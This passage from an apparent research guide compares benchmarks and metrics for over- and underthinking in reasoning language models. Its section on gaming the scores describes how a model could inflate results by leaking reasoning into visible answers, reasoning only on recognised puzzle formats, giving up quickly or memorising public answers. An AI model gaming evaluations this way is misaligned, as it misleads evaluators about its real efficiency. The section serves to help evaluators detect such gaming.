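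The oracle in this test chooses a mode based only on which half a question comes from. It uses direct mode for the easy half and thinking mode for the hard half. An oracle that chose the better mode for each question could score higher, for example by reasoning briefly on the few easy questions that direct mode gets wrong.

Models trained to use less reasoning often did better on the easy half of the benchmark but worse on the hard half, where accuracy fell in five of the six combinations of model and training method tested. One method, SB-DS, cut the thinking tokens of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on easy questions by 91 per cent and raised its area score from 25.4 to 73.9. But the model's accuracy on the hard half fell from 23.6 to 14.5 per cent, so its combined score barely changed, from 24.5 to 24.3. AdaptThink was the only method that improved both halves, and it raised the combined score to 38.3.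 It cut thinking tokens by 82 per cent across the whole easy half, but by only 37 per cent on easy questions outside mathematics.

With another method, L1, the same model used 12 per cent fewer thinking tokens on the easy half, yet its area score fell from 25.4 to 19.9. The score can fall even when total token use drops because of the 1,000-token limit. Shortening a response from 3,000 tokens to 2,000 does not raise the score, but lengthening one from 300 to 500 lowers it.

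Small changes to the prompt also had large effects on the combined score. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, adding "Don't overthink" cut thinking tokens on the easy half by 23 per cent and raised the combined score from 26.3 to 34.0. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" increased tokens by 10 per cent and lowered the combined score to 18.3. Accuracy on either half changed by about one point at most. Two evaluators testing the same model with different prompts could therefore report combined scores almost 16 points apart.

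The researchers also added irrelevant options to the multiple-choice questions. Across five Qwen3 models, each extra option added about 42 thinking tokens. At that rate, going from 4 options to 12 would add about 336 tokens and lower the score for a correct answer within the limit by a third of a point, although the question is no harder. Models also used more tokens on questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact. Both results suggest that the length of these models' reasoning depends partly on the form of the question.

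### When reasoning on an easy question is worthwhile

The combined score counts reasoning on the easy half as waste, but that reasoning helps some models. Turning thinking on raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the easy half from 97.4 to 99.3 per cent, cutting its errors by almost three-quarters, but lowered its area score from 97.4 to 71.3.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on the value of a correct answer. The area score sets this value at 1,000 thinking tokens, or 4 cents at $40 per million. At the same price, Sonnet's average of 706 tokens would cost 2.8 cents per question, for a gain of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy. By the previous section's cost test, thinking on every question would pay for itself if a correct answer were worth more than about $1.50, ignoring the delay. It would be worth that to a pharmacist checking a dose, but probably not to someone playing in a pub quiz.

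Reasoning only on the questions that Sonnet gets wrong in direct mode would be better still. OptimalThinkingBench can't identify these questions, because it decides whether reasoning is needed for each half of the benchmark as a whole, regardless of the model being tested. A correct answer after 400 tokens of reasoning earns 0.6 whether or not the model could have answered correctly in direct mode.

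The hard half has the opposite weakness, because a model's score doesn't drop if it uses 50,000 tokens to simplify a fraction. The tasks are also hard for two specific Qwen3 models, and a stronger model may be able to count letters or simplify fractions without extended reasoning. The share of the hard half that needs reasoning is likely to shrink as models improve, so the researchers would have to repeat their filter with newer models.

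### LLMThinkBench's relative score

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, took a simpler approach. Their benchmark, LLMThinkBench, consists of 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list, adding numbers or finding a median. A program generates new problems for each test, so models cannot have memorised the answers. The researchers tested 53 models and variants, and scored each on accuracy *A* and token efficiency *E*:

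*E* = 1 − (*T* − *T*min) / (*T*max − *T*min)

score = 2 × *A* × *E* / (*A* + *E*)

*T* is the model's average number of output tokens, and *T*min and *T*max are the lowest and highest averages among the models tested. Srivastava and colleagues call the result the Overthinking Score, although a higher score means less overthinking.

Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 78.9 per cent of the problems with an average of 379 tokens, for a score of 0.863. Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, solved 72.2 per cent with 6,066 tokens and scored 0.352. Any sensible score would rank it lower on these tasks, since it used more tokens and solved fewer problems. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no thinking mode, had the best score, 0.930. The benchmark has no set of hard problems, so it gives no credit for reasoning when a problem requires it.

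The efficiency formula counts all output tokens, so a model can't improve its efficiency by moving reasoning into the visible answer. The formula also counts the tokens of wrong answers, so a short wrong answer raises efficiency. The published scores imply a scale from about zero to about 7,900 tokens. On that scale, the four invented responses from earlier would have an efficiency of 0.95 and a score of 0.84 (ignoring the tokens in their visible answers), compared with an area score of 0.45.

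A model's score also depends on which other models are in the test. If someone added a model that averaged 20,000 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's efficiency would rise from 0.23 to 0.70 and its score from 0.35 to 0.71, although its answers would be the same. Scores from two versions of the leaderboard are comparable only if both use the same scale.

Srivastava and colleagues appear to have swapped the scores of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The 14B model solved 86.5 per cent of the problems with 3,608 tokens, and the 32B model solved 84.1 per cent with 2,846. The scale that fits the other models gives 0.668 for the 14B model and 0.727 for the 32B, but they print these two figures in reverse and cite them as a case of a smaller model beating a larger one.

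OptimalThinkingBench and LLMThinkBench both combine two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. LLMThinkBench states in an appendix that the harmonic mean can't exceed the lower score, but its own example contradicts this, since 90 per cent accuracy and 10 per cent efficiency give 0.18. The harmonic mean can reach almost twice the lower score, so a respectable combined score can hide a very poor one.

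The researchers also varied the effort setting. o3 solved 97 per cent of the problems at low, medium and high effort, while its token use rose by about 8 per cent, which they interpret as diminishing returns. This result is good evidence that o3 doesn't need high effort for arithmetic. But because only 3 per cent of the problems were left to solve, the test cannot show how high effort affects performance on harder problems.

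### HRBench and its output limit

Ning and colleagues avoid a combined score in HRBench and report accuracy and output tokens side by side. They ran the six hybrid models from the previous section on MATH500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and two sets of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. They compared three strategies for switching between modes:

- **Prompting** tells the model to judge the difficulty of a problem and choose how much to reason.
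- **Routing**, described earlier, has the model judge the difficulty in a separate call first.
- **Speculative switching** starts in direct mode. If the answer contains words such as "wait", or the model was unsure of too many tokens, it starts again in thinking mode. The token count includes both attempts.

They also reimplemented a dozen existing methods. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

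| Method | Output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch-of-Thought (prompts for very brief reasoning in direct mode) | 3,500 | 52.9% |
| Always direct | 5,500 | 52.4% |
| Prompting | 12,400 | 57.6% |
| Budget-Guidance (names a token budget in the prompt) | 12,400 | 61.4% |
| Routing | 14,300 | 54.0% |
| Always thinking | 16,400 | 50.9% |
| S1 (limits thinking to 16,384 tokens) | 18,700 | 57.6% |
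| Speculative switching | 21,200 | 55.8% |
| RASC (compares several reasoned answers) | 83,000 | 63.4% |

The accuracies are averages of the five benchmark results. Ning and colleagues report averages 10 points lower for every method, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but the differences between methods are the same.

Reporting accuracy and token use separately lets readers decide how to weigh one against the other. Some methods are a poor choice under any weighting, because another method is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. Sketch-of-Thought beats direct mode on both measures, and Budget-Guidance beats routing, always thinking and speculative switching on both. The choice between Sketch-of-Thought, Budget-Guidance and RASC depends on how many tokens a correct answer is worth.

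Qwen3.5-9B's slightly higher average accuracy in direct mode (see the previous section) comes mainly from code, where direct mode led by 14 points on LiveCodeBench and 9 on Codeforces.

The cap on response length, rather than reasoning itself, may explain this. Ning and colleagues capped every response at 32,768 tokens, and thinking mode averaged more than 16,000 tokens on both programming benchmarks, so many responses could have reached the cap before the model finished its program. The S1 results support this explanation. S1 stops the thinking at 16,384 tokens, which leaves about as many for the answer. It solved 43.7 per cent of LiveCodeBench and 35.2 per cent of Codeforces, compared with 35.9 and 32.8 per cent for direct mode.

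The S1 comparison is imperfect because S1 changed more than the limit. On MATH500, for example, it used 16,300 tokens, compared with 9,100 for ordinary thinking. The researchers also had the model always pick its most likely next token, which can trap long reasoning in a loop until it reaches the cap. A count of truncated responses would show how much of the gap the cap explains. Without that count, the result is better evidence about thinking under this cap than about whether Qwen3.5-9B needs to reason about code.

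Direct mode also included reasoning. It averaged 12,800 tokens on AIME, far more than an answer alone needs, so much of the output was probably leaked reasoning.

The ranking of strategies also depended on the model. Ning and colleagues describe prompting as a consistent "win-win" that raises accuracy and saves tokens compared with always thinking. Their results show this for only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5:

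| Model | Change in accuracy with prompting | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +1.4 points | +10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.7 points | −24% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −3.5 points | −80% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −5.2 points | −39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +7.3 points | +3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +6.9 points | −17% |

Prompting made gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B use far fewer tokens but lowered their accuracy, a tradeoff that may or may not be worthwhile. It made DeepSeek-V3.1 much more accurate while using slightly more tokens.

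Further training of Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning cut the router's average token use from 14,300 to 5,000, while accuracy rose only from 54.0 to 54.6 per cent. On AIME, the trained router used 7,100 tokens, fewer than either fixed mode, so much of the saving probably comes from its third option, thinking within a small token budget.

### How a model could game these scores

A developer can train a model to raise one of these scores without improving its decisions about reasoning. On OptimalThinkingBench, the simplest way is leakage, which moves reasoning into the visible answer, because the easy half counts only tokens marked as thinking. If Qwen3-8B wrote all of its reasoning in the visible answer and gave the same final answers, its area score would rise from 16.3 to 98.1 and its combined score from 24.3 to 64.2. That combined score would be slightly higher than the oracle router's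 63.7 for the same model, even though Qwen3-8B would save no tokens.

According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), when developers train a hybrid model in direct mode, much of the improvement comes from reasoning that leaks into the answer. A developer who rewarded correct answers with few thinking tokens might therefore, without anyone intending to cheat, get a model that reasons just as much outside those tokens.

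A model could also learn to recognise the benchmark's hard questions by their format. The hard half has only 11 puzzle formats and two kinds of contest problem, and few of the easy questions look like them. A model that reasoned only on familiar puzzle formats and contest problems would come close to the oracle router's score. It could still choose badly when to reason in a product where some short, plain questions are difficult.

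| Score | What it rewards | How a model could game it | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | Correct answers at any cost | Reason at length on everything | Average output tokens |
| OptimalThinkingBench, area score | Correct answers with few thinking tokens | Move the reasoning into the visible answer | Total output tokens and a check for leakage |
| OptimalThinkingBench, combined score | A high area score and correct answers to hard problems | Reason only on familiar puzzle and contest formats | New puzzle types, and hard questions that look easy |
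| LLMThinkBench, Overthinking Score | Correct answers and shorter outputs than other models | Never reason, and give up quickly on problems it would probably get wrong | Harder problems, and the average length of wrong answers |
| HRBench, accuracy and tokens | More correct answers for the same number of tokens | Memorise answers to public problems and give them without reasoning | Newly written problems |

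## Finding reasoning that continues past its use

A paired run can show that reasoning was unnecessary, but not when a long stretch of reasoning stopped helping. To find that point, an evaluator has to read the trace, the full text of the model's reasoning on one question. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, using early models whose reasoning was visible. They asked one of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, for the sum of 2 and 3. It reached 5 within the first 39 tokens of a 901-token response, then reached it 12 more times by methods such as counting objects, subtracting and converting the numbers to binary. The benchmark scores in the previous section would not separate those 39 tokens from the rest.

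### Marking the first correct answer

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the trace into steps.
2. Find the answer that the model has reached, or would give, after each step.
3. Compare these answers with the answer key and mark the first correct one.
4. Follow the rest of the trace to see whether the model keeps that answer.

EvalScope's *Evaluating the Thinking Efficiency of Models*, a guide to a software tool, describes splitting a trace at blank lines, at marker words such as "alternatively" and "but wait", or at breaks that another language model inserts. Smaller steps can place the first correct answer earlier, and they give the evaluator more chances to see the answer change.

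*MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical models, distinguishes two ways to find the model's answer at each step, which are reading an answer the trace already states and forcing the model to answer from a partial trace. To force an answer, the evaluator cuts the trace, adds a line that ends the reasoning and lets the model finish. This works at any point, even before the first step, but the answer may be a guess that the model would not have offered by itself. EvalScope instead reads the trace, using a judge model to find the first step with the correct answer. Any mistake the judge makes affects the score.

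Take an invented trace of 1,000 tokens on a word problem whose right answer is 18. It has two possible endings:

| Tokens | What the model does | Answer at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has not started reasoning | 24 |
| 1–250 | Sets up an equation and solves it | 18 (right) |
| 251–400 | Puts 18 back into the problem to check it | 18 |
| 401–850 | Solves the same equation twice more | 18 |
| 851–1,000, ending A | Restates the result | 18 |
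| 851–1,000, ending B | Decides that the question meant something else | 9 |

The model first reaches the right answer at token 250, then generates another 750 tokens, which cost three cents at $40 per million. This extra reasoning leaves the answer unchanged in ending A but makes it wrong in ending B.

### Outcome and process efficiency

Chen and colleagues proposed two measures. They call each part of a response that contains an explicit answer a solution. Outcome efficiency is the share of tokens that the model used to reach its first correct solution:

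outcome efficiency = (1/*N*) × Σ σ × (tokens up to the first correct answer / total tokens)

*N* is the number of questions, and σ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3, outcome efficiency is 39/901, or 4.3 per cent.

Process efficiency gives credit for variety, since a second method can be a real check on the first:

process efficiency = (1/*N*) × Σ (tokens in solutions that use a new strategy / total tokens)

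GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions to 2 + 3 into seven strategies. Together, the first solution for each strategy used 323 tokens, giving a process efficiency of 35.8 per cent.

Neither measure shows whether the model kept its answer. In the invented trace, suppose that the judge counts the substitution check as a second strategy and the new reading of the question in ending B as a third:

| | Ending A | Ending B |
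|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Right | Wrong |
| Outcome efficiency | 25% | 25% |
| Process efficiency | 40% | 55% |
| EvalScope's token efficiency | 25% | 0% |

Outcome efficiency is the same for both endings because σ depends on whether any solution was correct, not just the final one. Process efficiency is higher for the ending with the wrong final answer because that metric doesn't measure correctness. EvalScope's version of outcome efficiency is zero when the final answer is wrong, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants a single figure.

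All three are ratios, so they don't penalise a model that is slow to reach its first answer. A model that first got the right answer at token 900 and stopped at 1,000 would have an outcome efficiency of 90 per cent, although it used as many tokens as the invented trace. The evaluator should also report the number of tokens before and after the first correct answer.

Chen and colleagues compared the two models on ASDiv, a set of primary-school word problems, and on the harder MATH500:

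| | Accuracy | Solutions per response | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, ASDiv | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ASDiv | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH500 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

When a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92 per cent of the time. Both models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest. EvalScope found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, whose token efficiency rose from 36 per cent on the easiest problems to 54 per cent on the hardest. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

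### The minimum reasoning budget and lost answers

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) used forced answers in *Thinking Past the Answer* to study what happens after a model first gets a question right. They split each trace into steps at line breaks and cut it after every step. At each cut they added the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box. They define the minimum reasoning budget as the number of steps before the first cut at which the model answers correctly. This budget is zero if the model can answer correctly without reasoning, and it depends on the model and the trace as well as the question.

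They call the reasoning beyond that point verbose overthinking if the model keeps the right answer, as in ending A, and harmful overthinking if it finishes with a wrong one, as in ending B. The harmful overthinking rate is the share of all questions on which the model had the right answer at some cut but finished with a wrong one.

For five models that reason about images, the minimum budget was often zero, even on benchmarks that researchers regard as demanding. The harmful rate was 3.9 per cent for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 23.3 per cent for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems. Two models also answered text-only questions:

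| | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On GPQA, Qwen3 reached the right answer at some point on 77.9 per cent of the questions but lost it on more than a quarter of those. Stopping at the first correct answer would have cut its average AIME trace from 373 steps to 30. The AIME figures are less certain because the set has only 30 problems and neither model's percentages correspond to a whole number of them. Caldarella and colleagues may therefore have used different subsets or numbers of runs.

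Some of these "lost" answers were probably only guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so a model guessing at random, independently at each of five cuts, would land on the right answer at some point and still finish on a wrong one 51 per cent of the time. With more than a hundred cuts per trace, a lucky guess along the way is even more likely.

Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing would produce more lost answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a guess is unlikely to be right. They found the opposite, with a harmful rate of 11 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 24 per cent for free-form ones. This is good evidence that guessing is not the whole explanation. However, the two groups contain different questions, and the free-form ones may be harder, so the result doesn't show that removing the options makes models lose more answers.

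An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by sampling several answers at each cut. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) describes this method, which keeps the partial trace fixed and resamples only the answer. This produces a curve of accuracy against thinking tokens. If nine of ten sampled answers are right, the model has probably solved the problem, while two of ten on a four-option question is no better than chance.

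Another check is to let the model continue several times from the same point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports such a test on 379 traces in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens. All four new continuations kept the answer in 348 traces, and at least two of the four lost it in only 13 (3.4 per cent). This rate is far below those in the table above. The models and questions differ, but the method probably matters too, since the number of lost answers depends on how often the evaluator asks the model for an answer.

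The same work shows that a model forced to answer partway through a trace may give a wrong answer but can still reach the right one if allowed to continue. At 90 points, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32 per cent of the time, and letting the model continue worked better.

### Checking, repetition and revision

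Reasoning after a first answer can do three different things, and token counts do not tell them apart.

A useful check, such as the substitution in the invented trace, tests the answer in a way that could expose a mistake. Checking seldom changes the answer. In *First Try Matters* (2025), which covers eight models, more than 90 per cent of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong, and usually under 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them, in each case by changing the format.

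Even so, removing all the checks may be a mistake. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own responses. When the shortened versions ended at the first correct solution, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 93.0 to 91.0 per cent and response length from 2,408 to 1,016 tokens. When they also included the second correct solution, accuracy was 92.8 per cent at 1,331 tokens. The two versions differ by only nine problems out of 500, but the result suggests that it is worth keeping one check and removing most of the rest.

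Redundant repetition returns to a result the model has already reached without testing it. In an example from *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash solves an arithmetic problem about the weight of apples and chocolate bars, then raises the possibility that the user copied the numbers wrong, that the bag weighs something, and that "25" should be "75". It returns to the same result each time, and the response is 2,583 tokens long. A program that looks for repeated phrases would miss this because the wording changes each time.

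Harmful revision replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In an example from Caldarella and colleagues, a model is asked what would happen to a food web if gulls disappeared. It first answers correctly that krill would decrease, then changes its answer to herring, even though it explains that herring would increase. A judge model sorted 4,842 such traces by the error that changed the answer. Most involved faulty logic or a misread image, and arithmetic was not the main cause for any model on any benchmark.

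Length alone is a weak sign of harmful revision. According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's wrong traces on AIME contained more unproductive self-reflection than its correct traces of similar length. To separate the three patterns, an evaluator needs to record the answer before and after each check and note whether the check used a new method.

### How excess differs between models

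The amount and form of excess reasoning also depend on the model. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters on simple questions, and found that thinking took five to twenty times as long as answering directly. They conclude that thinking stops helping on simple reasoning tasks once a model has more than about 4 to 8 billion parameters. These are their results for some of the Qwen3 models, with direct accuracy first and thinking accuracy second:

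| Parameters | First-grade word problems | Date arithmetic | Easy logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 87.7% → 97.4% | 5.0% → 35.4% | 26.7% → 75.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 94.9% → 99.5% | 56.3% → 85.8% | 61.7% → 96.3% |
| 4 billion | 99.5% → 100% | 91.7% → 97.1% | 91.3% → 100% |
| 8 billion | 97.4% → 99.0% | 86.4% → 90.0% | 89.2% → 99.6% |
| 32 billion | 94.9% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 99.6% |
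| 235 billion | 97.4% → 100% | 95.9% → 99.4% | 96.3% → 100% |

The threshold fits the first two tasks reasonably well. On date arithmetic, the 32-billion-parameter model was already perfect in direct mode, yet thinking increased its output from 63 words to 1,004. The threshold does not fit the logic puzzles, where thinking raised the same model's accuracy by 12 points and less than doubled its output. A developer who turned thinking off for every "simple" question on a large model would lose those 12 points on the puzzles.

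Zhang and colleagues then examined the traces of four larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro split each trace into sub-thoughts, each of which proposes an answer, and labelled how each relates to earlier ones, for example as a verification, a correction or a return to an abandoned path. In traces with at least three different answers, they found two patterns:

- **Explorer.** The right answer can turn up at any stage, and the model goes on looking for alternatives after finding it. Only the largest model, Qwen3-235B, showed this pattern.
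- **Late Landing.** The early answers are mostly wrong, and the right one tends to be the last that the model proposes. The model then verifies it again and again. The other three models showed this pattern.

In an Explorer trace, the model may discard a right answer, while in a Late Lander trace it mainly wastes tokens at the end. Cutting a Late Lander trace early may stop the model before it reaches its answer.

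They also propose a new definition of overthinking, as reasoning that continues after the marginal return has dropped below a threshold ε:

marginal return = change in performance / change in amount of thought

On a harder date task, in which models had to add thousands of days to a date, the return fell below the threshold after the eighth sub-thought. A ninth changed Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 63.3 to 62.1 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 84.8 to 85.1. Because this definition uses average performance over many questions, a single lucky answer has little effect. But researchers have to choose ε, as they do the price of reasoning in the cost test for paired runs. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0 for one model and 1 for the other after seeing the curves.

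### Stopping without the answer key

A model cannot stop at its first correct answer, because it has no answer key. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge this and present stopping at the first correct answer as an upper bound, not a usable method. Evaluators should also take this into account when interpreting the extra tokens, since a check that confirms a right answer may look wasteful afterwards, but its result wasn't available when the model began it.

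A fair test of checking counts its effect on all the answers, including those that were wrong at first. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 920 of 1,000 problems, and it then spends 750 tokens checking each answer. It corrects 20 of the 80 wrong answers and changes 9 of the 920 right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 92.0 to 93.1 per cent. At $40 per million tokens, the checking costs $30, or about $2.70 for each extra right answer. An evaluator who looked only at the 920 traces that started out right would see nine losses and no gains, and wrongly conclude that checking lowers accuracy.

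Usable stopping rules have to rely on something the model or its operator can observe. Caldarella and colleagues stopped a trace when the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Stop after 5 unchanged steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Stop after 2 unchanged steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

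They conclude that shortening a trace reduces wasted reasoning but not harmful overthinking. But the harmful rates are hard to interpret. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of questions on which the model ever had the right answer, and cutting a trace short can't increase that share. Here the sum rises from 76.6 to 82.7 per cent with the five-step rule, so the rates may come from different runs or use different denominators. The accuracy figures are safer evidence, and they show that the rule saved at least half of the steps but lowered accuracy by two to three points.

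The other comparison is more favourable to short traces. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between thinking and answering directly, averaged 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker. The two were almost equally accurate, and DualMind-VLM had a lower harmful rate (8.6 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent). Since they are different models, the shorter traces may not be the reason for the lower rate.

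Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stops when the model has verified the same answer several times in a row. On the harder date task, it helped one model and hurt the other:

| Model and rule | Accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, full trace | 52.9% | 2,722 |
| Qwen3-235B, stop after 2 verifications | 62.2% | 1,315 |
| Qwen3-32B, full trace | 83.8% | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-32B, stop after 2 verifications | 68.9% | 1,874 |
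| Qwen3-32B, stop after 3 verifications | 80.2% | 2,463 |

The result for Qwen3-235B partly answers the objection, since a stopping rule that did not use the answer key made the model more accurate and let it use less compute. However, the same rule lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 15 points. Developers therefore need to tune a stopping rule for each model and test it on questions not used for tuning.

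### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Studies of whole responses also find cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, which researchers call inverse scaling. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits there are (always two).

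The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. The controlled design asked for more or less reasoning, using budgets for Claude and open-weight models and effort levels for OpenAI's models. The natural design let the model determine the length, sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across ranks.

Claude Opus 4 counted the fruits almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but in both designs its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its traces grew longer. When the irrelevant text was Python code, accuracy in the controlled design fell to about 80 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 per cent with five distractors, but only in the natural design.

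A model may write more when it is confused, so the longest of five responses can be worse without its length being the cause. In the controlled design, the evaluator sets the reasoning budget, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that asking for more reasoning caused it. By that standard, the case that asking for more reasoning lowers accuracy is strong for Opus 4 and weak for DeepSeek-R1.

In the traces, models considered the simple answer, then returned to the distracting details and tried to use every number in the prompt, which suggests why performance fell. Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

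Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. Their results show that longer reasoning can make a model worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because they designed most of the tasks to expose this weakness. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar decline on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

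Reasoning models may also do poorly at social reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. The hardest, HiToM, has questions about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four such layers. Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on one test, worse on another and had mixed results on HiToM, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9 per cent and its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4.

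More reasoning also seemed to hurt on HiToM. o3's accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent at its lowest effort level to 69.3 at its highest, while effort made almost no difference on the other two tests. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1 per cent in thinking mode, 55.8 in direct mode and 70.6 when Gong and colleagues stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Removing the multiple-choice options raised its score in thinking mode to 62.9 per cent. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that models had been trying to justify the listed options instead of following the story.

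A limit on output length could explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters (roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens), so many may have hit the cap before the model gave an answer. In that case, stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens would have helped by leaving room for an answer, and high effort could have hurt o3 by using up that room. The cap in HRBench was 16 times as high but raised the same doubt about reasoning on code. A count of truncated responses would help settle the question in both cases.

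## Finding reasoning that is missing, too short or abandoned

A wrong answer is a case of underthinking only if the model would have done better by reasoning more, or by sticking with reasoning it had already begun. Underthinking takes three forms, and each needs its own test:

| Problem | What the model did | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing reasoning | Answered directly | Run the item again in thinking mode |
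| Reasoning that is too short | Reasoned, but stopped too soon | Run the item again at a higher effort level or with a larger budget |
| Abandoned reasoning | Began an approach that would have worked, then dropped it | Cut the trace at the end of that approach and have the same model continue it |

In each test, a higher success rate is evidence of underthinking. If none of the tests raises the success rate, the item is probably too hard for the model, and stopping early only saved tokens. As with paired runs, a single success may be luck, so each test needs many runs per setting.

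### Missing reasoning

Once paired runs have shown which items need reasoning, the evaluator can calculate the share of those items that the model answered directly, which equals one minus recall.

In a product, the evaluator can rerun a sample of the requests that the model answered directly. Even if few of them needed reasoning, the model may still be missing a large share of the requests that do. Suppose a model reasons on 30 of 1,000 requests, and 2 per cent of the other 970 needed reasoning. It missed about 19 requests. Even if all 30 requests with reasoning needed it, recall is only 61 per cent.

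The length of a request poorly predicts whether a model needs to reason about it. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on simple tasks with inputs of increasing length. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy on tasks such as finding the majority value in a list soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect at every effort level. But on other tasks, such as finding the maximum, models could be almost perfect without reasoning, however long the input.

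In agents, the evaluator has to look for missing reasoning turn by turn, and a later section covers Claude Code turns with no reasoning.

### Reasoning that stops too soon

The best-known evidence that models stop too soon comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

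Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. As the puzzles grew, the models used more thinking tokens until accuracy approached zero. Beyond that point they used fewer, though most were still far below the limit. The drop in token use was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The researchers interpreted this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

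Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. In another person's replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules, had no solution because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held three. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

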